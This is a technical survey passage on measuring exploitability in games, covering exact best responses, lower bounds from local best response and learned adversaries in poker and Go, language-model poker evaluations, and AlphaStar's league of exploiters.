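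Rudolph and colleagues do not consider their hypothesis proved. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, suspect that R-NaD did poorly because of its unusual update rule, not its equilibrium-seeking design. Like R-NaD, their algorithm keeps replacing its reference policy, but it uses standard policy-gradient updates. They report that its exploitability is as low as or lower than that of earlier methods in games including Leduc, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

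### Learned models and machine-written programs

Some programs learn a model of the game and train or search inside it. An exact score is especially useful here because the best responder plays the real game, not the learned one. Holeček and Lisý's system, NashDreamer, trains a network to predict how a game unfolds, then trains the policy partly on games simulated with that network. In their Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe experiments, a version of NashDreamer using R-NaD reached the final exploitability of R-NaD alone with only about a quarter as much real play.

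In Leduc, however, NashDreamer's default settings produced more exploitable policies than R-NaD alone. The learned model did not accurately capture how the cards are dealt, and even a retuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card. As with the abstractions in limit hold'em, a policy that solves a flawed model of the game can be a poor policy in the real game.

For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý could only train opponents against the finished policies, which gives lower bounds on NashConv. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, the average bound was 0.168 with NashDreamer and 0.356 with R-NaD alone, although both varied widely between runs. Matches between the two showed no difference in win rate.

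In *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) present LAMIR, a program that uses a learned model to search during play. It groups similar information sets and runs CFR+ on the next few moves. They computed its exploitability exactly in two small games, five-card Goofspiel and the bidding game Oshi-Zumo. With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than R-NaD after the same amount of training. When every information set in Goofspiel had its own group, some exploitability remained, mainly because the model mispredicted payoffs. They could not compute exploitability exactly in Goofspiel with 10 to 15 cards, where the evidence is instead LAMIR's win rate of 54% to 80% against R-NaD.

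Language models can also write game-playing programs, whose policies researchers can score in the same way. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* also uses exact exploitability, for learning algorithms that language models devised. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edit search programs and kept the versions that did best in play, without considering exploitability. In Leduc, the best combination of components had an exploitability of 0.907 chips per hand, compared with 2.374 for random play. This result is modest, since a player who folds to every bet loses at most the one-chip ante per hand.

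Adding one more evolved component, which guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions, raised the figure to 1.207, worse than always folding. In Liar's Dice, adding it raised the figure from 0.475 to 0.570. Li and colleagues explain that a best responder can choose actions that make these guesses wrong.

### What studies of language models measure

Researchers usually assess a language model's own play by its winnings. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in Leduc and limit hold'em against four conventional programs. Each pair played 50 deals twice, swapping seats the second time. The strongest opponent in theory was CFR+ in Leduc and Deep CFR, a neural approximation of CFR, in limit hold'em. The table gives each model's total result in chips over 100 games.

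| Model | Released | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2024 | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | −25 | −57.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | −71 | −206.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | −8 | −167 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | −54 | −73.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | −24 | −205 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | −8 | −117 |

Every model lost to both programs, but many of the individual results could be due to luck. Bowling and colleagues used a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, which is 10 chips in these games. At that level, chance typically moves a 100-hand total by about 100 chips, although reversing the seats reduces this. Some models beat weaker opponents. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 41.5 chips from NFSP in Leduc.

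These losses are weak evidence about exploitability. Neither CFR+ nor Cepheus targets an opponent's weaknesses, and Hyperborean 2009 lost little to Cepheus despite being highly exploitable. GPT-4o could therefore have a very large best-response gap in Leduc even though it lost only 0.08 chips per game.

Dai and colleagues also found models whose actions contradicted their stated reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. Training on expert examples improved the style of the reasoning more than the play, so the team trained a model to use a poker solver, which made its play much stronger. Such a system's best-response gap would depend heavily on the solver.

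The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better. *PokerSkill* (2026) argues that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. But expert-level results would not show how exploitable the models are, just as Polaris's win over professionals did not show how exploitable it was.

Other studies compare a model's decisions with equilibrium play. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in Kuhn poker, Leduc and three other small games. At each decision, they also asked the model for the probability of each possible hidden state. They measured the distance between its answer and the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent as half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1. When the models had no memory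 of earlier games, their average distances were between 0.25 and 0.29. The models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance.

Resemblance to an equilibrium also differs from a best-response gap because a game can have several equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player may bet the Jack with any probability from zero to one third, provided it bets the King three times as often and adjusts how often it calls with the Queen. Equilibrium strategies therefore range from never betting the King to always betting it. If a policy that plays the always-bet equilibrium is compared with the never-bet one, it gets the worst possible score for that decision even though its exploitability is zero.

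Kingston and colleagues review GTBench and the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which score results against opponents, and PokerBench, which counts how often a model picks the solver's action. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) compares language models by their results in Liar's Poker. None of these evaluations measures the exploitability of a language model's policy.

### One model, many policies

Leduc's 936 information sets are few enough to query a language model at each one, but the answers may not form a single policy table. An information set specifies only what a player knows, so a prompt can present the same cards and bets as a list, a story or a record of play. The model may act differently in each case, which makes the prompt part of the policy under test. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a variant of Kuhn poker with letters for cards and different bet sizes. Relabeling the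 cards alone would not change any best response, but a model trained on text about Kuhn poker might recognize only one of the versions.

Sampling temperature also matters. At temperature 0, a language model always picks its most probable next word, so it ordinarily gives the same action every time, which is a serious weakness in games like rock-paper-scissors. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. Kingston and colleagues looked at 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model's action never varied with the state of the game in 16 of these combinations at temperature 0, but in only 5 at temperature 0.2.

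If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of an action depends on every line of reasoning that could lead to it, so researchers have to estimate that probability by sampling many answers. With 100 answers per information set, Leduc takes 93,600 queries, and each probability can still easily be off by 5 percentage points. On average, these errors make the policy look more exploitable than it is, because the computed best response takes advantage of them. Suppose a model bluffs with the Jack in Kuhn poker exactly a third of the time, which leaves an opponent with the Queen indifferent between calling and folding. If the sample contains too many bluffs, calling appears to win extra chips, and if it contains too few, folding appears better.

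A model that sees earlier hands can respond differently to the same cards and bets, so the table describing its policy must cover the whole match rather than a single hand. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets and five possible betting sequences per hand, so a player who remembers only the betting in the last ten hands could face 12 × 5^10 situations, or about 117 million. Researchers can avoid this by clearing the memory before every hand, but they then measure a different policy from the one that plays a match with its memory intact.

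## Lower bounds from search and from trained opponents

In games too large for an exact best-response calculation, such as no-limit hold'em and Go, researchers build a strong opponent and measure how much it wins against the program under test, called the victim, whose policy stays fixed. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which may be much higher.

### Why one opponent gives a bound

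No opponent can do more damage than the worst-case one. Suppose the victim plays $\pi_v$ and researchers have built an opponent that plays $\hat\pi$. If $v$ is the game value for the victim and $u_v$ its average payoff, then

$$\varepsilon(\pi_v) = v - \min_{\pi'} u_v(\pi_v, \pi') \;\ge\; v - u_v(\pi_v, \hat{\pi})$$

When the players alternate seats, the game value is zero and the right-hand side is what the opponent wins per game. If an opponent averages 500 mbb/g, the policy's exploitability is therefore at least 500 mbb/g. This bound holds however crude the opponent's methods are, but a weak opponent makes it loose.

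The argument requires a legal opponent, meaning one that acts only on what a player in its seat could see. Like the best responder in the definition of exploitability, it may know the victim's whole policy but not the cards the victim holds.

The bound also depends on the opponent's average winnings over all possible deals, which a match only estimates. Holeček and Lisý trained ten opponents against each policy, differing only in their random seeds, and used the highest result because it gives the tightest bound. If match results are noisy, the best opponent should be scored again on new games, because the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck.

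A copy of the victim is always available as an opponent without any search. It breaks even on average when the two alternate seats, so exploitability must be at least zero. Finding an opponent that loses to the victim doesn't raise this lower bound. Holeček and Lisý use the same idea to check their training. If a trained opponent earns less than the victim's own policy would have earned in its place, they mark the result as a failed search.

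### Looking one action ahead

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), the standard test for no-limit hold'em. LBR plays ordinary hands against the victim and chooses each action with a short calculation instead of working out a complete policy in advance.

The calculation starts from the victim's range, which is the probability that the victim holds each possible pair of private cards. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to the 1,225 pairs that don't include its own cards. Whenever the victim acts, LBR looks up how often the victim would take that action with each pair and updates the range by Bayes' rule. If $r(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$, and the victim takes action $a$ in public situation $s$, the new probability is

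$$r'(h) = \frac{r(h)\,\pi_v(a \mid s, h)}{\sum_{g} r(g)\,\pi_v(a \mid s, g)}$$

These probabilities are exact because LBR knows the victim's policy and doesn't group hands together.

LBR then compares its options on the assumption that nobody will bet again after its own action. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the probability that LBR's hand wins if play continues to the end, averaged over the victim's range and all the shared cards still to come. Folding counts as zero, and calling is worth

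$$wP - (1-w)c$$

For a bet or raise of $b$, LBR also looks up how often the victim would fold. If that probability is $f$, and $w'$ is LBR's chance of beating the hands that don't fold, the bet is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

LBR takes the option with the highest value.

Suppose all the shared cards are out, the pot is 10 big blinds and the victim is equally likely to hold a weak, medium or strong hand. The victim always checks (declines to bet) with the weak and medium hands, and checks half the time with the strong one. After a check, the probabilities of the weak, medium and strong hands are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If LBR's hand beats only the weak one, checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. The victim would call a bet of 10 only with the strong hand, so betting wins the pot 80% of the time and loses 10 otherwise. That makes the bet worth 8 − 2 = 6 big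 blinds, so LBR bluffs.

The test is fast enough to run on programs that search before each move. If one search gives the victim's actions for all its possible hands at once, a test with $n$ bet sizes takes about $n + 1$ times as long as an ordinary match.

LBR's main weakness is that it plans only one action ahead. Consider a victim that calls every bet, with stacks of 200 big blinds. A best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those, so it earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earned only 34 because it bet everything as soon as its chances passed 50%, sometimes before a card that ruined its hand. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds, it earned 49.

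### Thousands of mbb/g from competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested LBR against Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and against two older versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. They could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too. The top three programs had finished within 24 mbb/g of one another. LBR played 100,000 hands for each result, with every deal played twice and the seats reversed. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g.

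| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, every program is exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times the 750 mbb/g that a player loses by folding every hand. In limit hold'em, the 2010 programs had exploitabilities of 135 to 422 mbb/g. The stakes explain part of the difference, since a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand of limit hold'em, compared with 200 in the competition's no-limit game. But a player who always folds loses the same amount in both games, and every limit program was exploitable for less than that.

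The best settings kept LBR from betting early. An early bet may look profitable because it makes the victim fold, but the victim would often have lost more money later in the hand. Extra options can therefore make LBR play worse, though they never hurt a true best response. Against Slumbot, LBR won 763 mbb/g when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start and 3,763 when it had to wait before betting.

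Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments, but LBR's results can't establish that. Both results are lower bounds, so Act1 may have worse weaknesses that a one-action search misses. Still, as in limit hold'em, the programs had far larger weaknesses than their close match results suggested.

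Like the limit programs, these four came from abstractions, but theirs also allow only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets any other amount, the program has to treat it as one of the allowed sizes, a step called translation. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the large losses to translation, but Lisý and Bowling's results point mainly to the grouping of hands. LBR won 4,789 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014 when it used only bet sizes in that program's abstraction, which need no translation, and slightly less, 4,675 mbb/g, with the full list of 56.

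Translation alone can cause losses just as large. Lisý and Bowling tested another program, Full Cards, which distinguished every possible hand but had only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in, and played with stacks of 100 big blinds. A full best response restricted to the same bet sizes would win 90 mbb/g from it. LBR, under the same restriction, lost 536. When LBR could use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A program that treats a bet of four times the pot as a pot-sized bet, for example, calls too often and pays off strong hands. Having the program translate bets randomly to one of the neighboring sizes only reduced its loss to 1,981.

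Full Cards also shows how far LBR's result can fall below what another opponent could win. LBR lost 536 mbb/g, while another opponent within the restricted game would have won 90, a difference of 626. Someone who saw only LBR's loss might have concluded that the program had no serious weakness, even in the full game.

### Programs that LBR did not beat

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that avoids translation by not storing a complete policy. At each decision, the program runs CFR on the next part of the game, starting from the actual cards and bets, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what lies beyond. The paper proves that the method's exploitability stays low if the network is accurate and the search is long enough. However, the proof no longer applies when the search leaves out most bet sizes, which it must do to play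 at human speed.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 486 mbb/g after a correction for luck. LBR lost to it in every setting Moravčík and colleagues tried. Later papers used the same test, as the table shows. Positive figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/g, negative figures are its losses, and a dash means the papers cited here give no result. LBR could bet only in the last two rounds.

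| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized or all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |
| ReBeL | – | −881 | – |
| Supremus | −951 | – | – |
| Student of Games | −434 | – | – |

ReBeL's result comes from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020). The last two come from *Student of Games* (Schmid and colleagues, 2021), which describes one program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. All of these programs except Full Cards search during play.

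DeepStack has the strongest record here, because LBR lost to it even with the 56 bet sizes that had let it exploit Full Cards. Moravčík and colleagues say this shows only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, not that it has none. Student of Games faced an LBR that could never bet, which lost 434 mbb/g. The same restricted LBR lost almost as much to Full Cards, 424 mbb/g, yet could exploit Full Cards for thousands once it was allowed to bet. Student of Games probably doesn't share that weakness, because it responds to the actual size of a bet, but a test without bets cannot confirm this.

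A larger loss by LBR also doesn't indicate a less exploitable policy. LBR lost more to ReBeL and Supremus than it would have lost by folding every hand. The most extreme case is a policy that Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained by self-play for four days on one GPU in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. The policy plays without search. Over 900,000 hands it was about level with a recent version of Slumbot, finishing 13.5 mbb/g ahead with a margin of error of 36.7. LBR lost 1,623 mbb/g to it. This result shows only that the policy's exploitability is at least −1,623 mbb/g, which is a weaker lower bound than the zero guaranteed by playing the policy against a copy of itself.

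The comparison with older programs is still somewhat informative. LBR finds weaknesses that come from grouping hands and translating bets, and the newer programs seem to have these to a lesser degree. LBR can't show whether the newer programs have weaknesses that take several actions to exploit.

Two later methods look further ahead. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) solves the next several moves against the fixed victim and uses a value function to estimate the rest of the game. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tests for no-limit poker programs, uses both LBR and an opponent trained to beat the victim by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

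### An opponent that learns

The published version of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers and colleagues, 2022) combines learning with search in a method called ISMCTS-BR. Finding a best response to a fixed victim is a one-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. ISMCTS-BR replaces LBR's rule that nobody bets again with a value network, which learns from experience how much each situation is worth. This makes the method usable in games where nobody knows a good rule of that kind.

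Before each action, the adversary (the policy trained to beat the victim) simulates many continuations of the game:

1. It calculates the exact probability of everything the victim might be hiding, given the victim's actions so far, and samples one possibility. In poker this is a pair of private cards.
2. It plays forward from there. On the victim's turns it follows the victim's policy. On its own turns it favors actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that its network recommends, with some allowance for actions it has rarely tried.
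3. When it reaches a situation that it has not yet searched, it stops and uses the value network's estimate, or the actual result if the game is over.
4. It adds this value to the running averages for the actions that led there.

After the last simulation, it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. The network then trains on the finished games. If $z$ is the result of a game, $v$ the network's prediction of it, $\mathbf{n}$ the share of simulations that went to each action and $\mathbf{p}$ the probabilities that the network had recommended, training minimizes

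$$(z - v)^2 - \mathbf{n}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the predictions, and the second makes the recommendations resemble the results of the search. The last term, with a small constant $k$, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ from growing too large.

The sampling in step 1 keeps the adversary within the rules of the game. The adversary is given the probability of each hand the victim could hold but not the actual hand, and its network learns values averaged over all possible hands. Earlier versions of this kind of search did not sample from the correct probabilities, so they would not find a best response even with unlimited time.

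Timbers and colleagues tested ISMCTS-BR in games where they could compute NashConv exactly. Against a victim that plays at random, its estimates were 98% of the exact value in Leduc hold'em, 95% to 97% in small versions of Goofspiel, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of Scotland Yard, in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Against CFR+ policies, which were stopped after ten rounds so that some weaknesses remained, the estimates were 94.9% to 99.9% of the exact value in the Goofspiel and Scotland Yard games.

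In limit hold'em, random play has a NashConv of 8,800 mbb/g. ISMCTS-BR found 7,960 of this and LBR found 5,690. Against a victim that always calls, which is exactly what LBR assumes, LBR found 2,310 of 2,330 mbb/g, slightly more than the 2,270 ISMCTS-BR found.

Learning a best response takes a lot of computing time. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's machine-learning chips. In the 2020 version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues reported that an exact best response in Leduc took 30 microseconds to compute, while the learned one took 150 seconds, five million times as long. They recommend the method only for games where exact calculation is impossible.

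### Slumbot again, and two equal gaps

High scores in small games did not carry over to no-limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that won 1,259 mbb/g against a reproduction of the 2016 Slumbot, which they built with help from Slumbot's author. That was more than the 522 and 763 that LBR had won when it could choose freely in every round. But it was far less than the 4,020 that LBR had won from the original Slumbot by checking and calling through the first two rounds and then choosing among folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets.

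The learned adversary had the same four actions available in every round, so it could have played the way LBR did. If the reproduction is faithful, training found less than a third of the available winnings. Timbers and colleagues point out that LBR's result depended on tuning by people who knew poker, while theirs did not. That is a good reason to use their method in unfamiliar games, where nobody can supply such advice. But in those games a learned bound may also be far too low, with no better bound to compare it against.

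Training an adversary can nevertheless show how hard a policy is to exploit, which exact exploitability doesn't measure. In Leduc, a policy that always folds is exploitable for 1 chip per hand, and a CFR+ policy stopped after seven rounds is exploitable for 1.01. But the adversary needed more training to exploit the CFR+ policy, since it can beat a player who always folds just by betting. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training as a second measure of strength.

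The lower bound depends on the adversary as well as the victim. In limit hold'em, LBR found 99% of the NashConv of a policy that always calls, but only 65% for random play, because exploiting random play requires planning several actions ahead. ISMCTS-BR found 97% and 90%, respectively.

### AlphaZero in Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. Its network recommends moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copies of AlphaZero as victims.

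The 2020 experiments by Timbers and colleagues show how a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the victim's strength. In chess, the adversary learned to beat a copy of the program saved after 50,000 training steps, but none saved after 100,000 or more. They think it failed against the later copies because it never won a first game to learn from. The chess program was not very strong, since even with search it could beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at level 5 but at no higher level. Stockfish at a high setting would probably have given a better lower bound than the trained adversary.

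In Go, the 2020 adversary learned to beat AlphaZero however long AlphaZero searched, although it took longer to find the weakness when the searches were longer. It exploited the computer's scoring rules. Before counting, human players remove stones that are certain to be captured, which would have made AlphaZero the winner, but the computer rules left those stones on the board. AlphaZero's network rated a win as very likely, so AlphaZero passed, which ended the game and gave the adversary the win. Exploitability depends on the rules in force, so this was a real weakness, although it would not matter against a person playing under the usual customs.

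For their 2022 paper, Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero for Go that differed in how the network learned to judge positions. AlphaZero MSE learned from the final result of each game, and AlphaZero TD25 used a target based on the position 25 steps later. MSE won only 23.25% of its games against TD25. At the end of training, the adversary won about 20% of its games against MSE and about 40% against TD25, with both versions running 800 simulations per move. They conclude that MSE was less exploitable than TD25, even though it lost their match.

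The figures don't establish this. If the players alternate colors, a copy of the victim wins half its games, so an adversary that wins 20% or 40% gives no positive bound. TD25 is itself a legal opponent for MSE, and it won 76.75% of their games. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, this puts MSE's exploitability at 0.535 or more, while the adversary's results leave TD25's bound at zero. The experiment does show that this adversary, with this amount of training, had more success against the stronger player, so match results did not predict how well it would do.

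Timbers and colleagues then switched to a curriculum in which the adversary first played against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, and then against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This let the adversary win some games from the beginning and build on what it had learned. Timbers and colleagues report that the curriculum raised the results to around 90%.

The final figure at full strength is less certain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained similar adversaries against the Go program KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they read the adversary's win rates from the earlier paper's training curves as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The 65% is the safer figure for the full program, and it corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at this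 setting plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. The earlier adversaries had won only 20% and 40% of their games against it, mainly because their training had given them too little to learn from.

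## AlphaStar and training against a league of exploiters

In the poker and Go experiments, the adversaries began training only after their victims had finished. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, faced adversaries throughout its training and learned from its losses to them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Their method builds on earlier ways of keeping self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

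### Cycles and fictitious play

Self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because a policy that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind (2019) describes a related problem in StarCraft II, whose units counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. Some good strategies take longer to learn, and a learner that drops them early gets no more practice with them, so they look even worse.

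Fictitious play avoids cycling by having each player respond to the opponent's whole history. Suppose both players open with Rock, then always choose the best response to the opponent's past moves, switching to the other move when two are tied. Over nine rounds, each plays Rock once, Paper twice, Scissors three times and then Rock three more times, for a total of four Rocks, two Papers and three Scissors. Someone who knew only these proportions could win 1/9 per round on average by playing either Paper or Rock. In this example, the average policy after $n$ rounds is exploitable for exactly $1/n$, although the latest move on its own remains fully exploitable.

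### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalized it by allowing any weighting. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a collection of policies for each player, starting with one that plays at random. It then repeats four steps:

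1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of each player's policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player to earn as much as possible against the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the collections.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use.

| Method | What each new policy trains against |
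|---|---|
| Independent learning, including ordinary self-play | The opponent's current policy, which is still learning |
| Iterated best response | The opponent's newest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All the opponent's finished policies, equally weighted |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium mixture of the opponent's finished policies |

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with Rock alone. The best response to Rock is Paper, so it adds Paper. The equilibrium between Rock and Paper is to play Paper, and the best response to that is Scissors, so it adds Scissors. The equilibrium is now an equal mixture of all three, and the method stops because nothing beats it. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to add every policy first, as it does here.

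Each new best response also measures how exploitable the current mixture is, but one trained with reinforcement learning gives only a lower bound.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that double oracle trains policies only against equilibrium mixtures, so the policies get no practice in situations those mixtures never reach. To address this weakness, they give every policy in the collection at least a small probability of being the opponent.

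### The league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

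AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Vinyals and colleagues explain that trial and error alone would miss many strategies. A policy that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to find a long, precise sequence of good actions by chance before aircraft helped it win more. During reinforcement learning, the main agents therefore sometimes received extra rewards for following build orders (sequences of buildings and units) from human games. Training also penalized all the agents for moving away from the imitation-trained policy.

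The league had 12 learning agents of three types. During training, frozen copies of these agents, called players, joined the pool of opponents.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% past main exploiters and main players they can no longer beat | Current main agents and some of their saved copies | All saved players |
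| When they save a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation-trained network | Never | After every save | After 25% of saves |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind entered against humans. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. An exploiter's strategy may lose badly to other opponents and still be useful, because the main agents have to learn to counter it. Resetting the exploiters pushes them to try different strategies.

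Playing all the saved players equally often would waste many games on opponents that an agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead use prioritized fictitious self-play, in which agent $A$ meets saved player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The sum is over all candidate opponents. The usual choice is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. An alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favors opponents near the agent's own level. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of three saved players if it wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against them.

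| Weighting | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | Opponent it beats 50% of the time | Opponent it beats 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The hard weighting brings training closer to the worst case that exploitability measures. If one exploiter among hundreds of players has found a strong counter-strategy, an agent that plays them all equally often can lose to it and still have a high average win rate. Under the hard weighting, the agent keeps playing that exploiter until it learns to win. But an agent that loses nearly every game learns little, so a main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games plays half of them against saved copies of the main agents, chosen with $f_{\text{var}}$.

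Training lasted 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's machine-learning chips and played 16,000 games at a time. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

### Evidence from inside the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters by training smaller leagues, with Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They measured the main agents' Elo rating, which summarizes match results, against a fixed set of test opponents. They also measured relative population performance, which compares whole leagues. If the matrix $M$ holds the win rates of league A's players against league B's, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the leagues' equilibrium mixtures, then

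$$\text{RPP}(A) = p_A^\top M\, p_B$$

Each league therefore plays its best mixture of players against the other league. A result of 50% means the leagues are equally strong.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures rose with each type of exploiter. The figure's caption does not name the opposing league for each percentage, so the order is more informative than the exact values.

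A comparison of training methods shows that a high Elo can hide forgetting. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from an equal mix of self-play and prioritized play against past versions. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46% during training, compared with about 70% for methods that included past opponents. Ordinary fictitious self-play forgot little but reached an Elo of only 1,143.

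In the full league, the main agents showed little sign of cycling. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, with win rates of 70% or more at each step. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. They also tested the main agents against 17 held-out validation agents, each trained to follow one hand-picked strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. They report that the main agents did better against these as training went on. (The caption of the relevant figure describes a rising share of validation agents that beat the main agents but calls this a sign of robustness, so it probably has the two sides reversed.)

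The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as further evidence that the main agents grew more robust. However, a main exploiter had at most 4 billion steps to find a weakness before it went back to imitating humans, while a main agent trained continuously for about 190 billion. The exploiters may have succeeded less often because the main agents had fewer weaknesses or because the remaining ones took longer to find.

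### A move that nobody in the league plays

A league can test its players only against strategies it contains or its exploiters discover. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league has one player for each move and mixes them equally. No player or mixture in the league can gain anything against the equal mixture, so a best-response gap computed within the league is zero.

Suppose the rules also allow a fourth move, Well, which beats Rock and Scissors and loses to Paper. Well wins two thirds of the time against the league's mixture and loses one third, for an average gain of 1/3 per round. The game value is still zero, since the rules are the same for both players, so the league's policy has an exploitability of 1/3. An equilibrium policy for the four-move game plays Paper, Scissors and Well equally often and never plays Rock.

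Relative population performance can reveal this weakness only if the opposing league includes Well. Even then it understates the loss, because it assumes the first league can adjust its mixture. Against a league with all four moves, the best mixture of the original three is 3/9 Rock, 4/9 Paper and 2/9 Scissors, which loses only 1/9 per round. If a tie counts as half a win, its relative population performance is 44%. The equal mixture the league actually plays would score 33% against Well.

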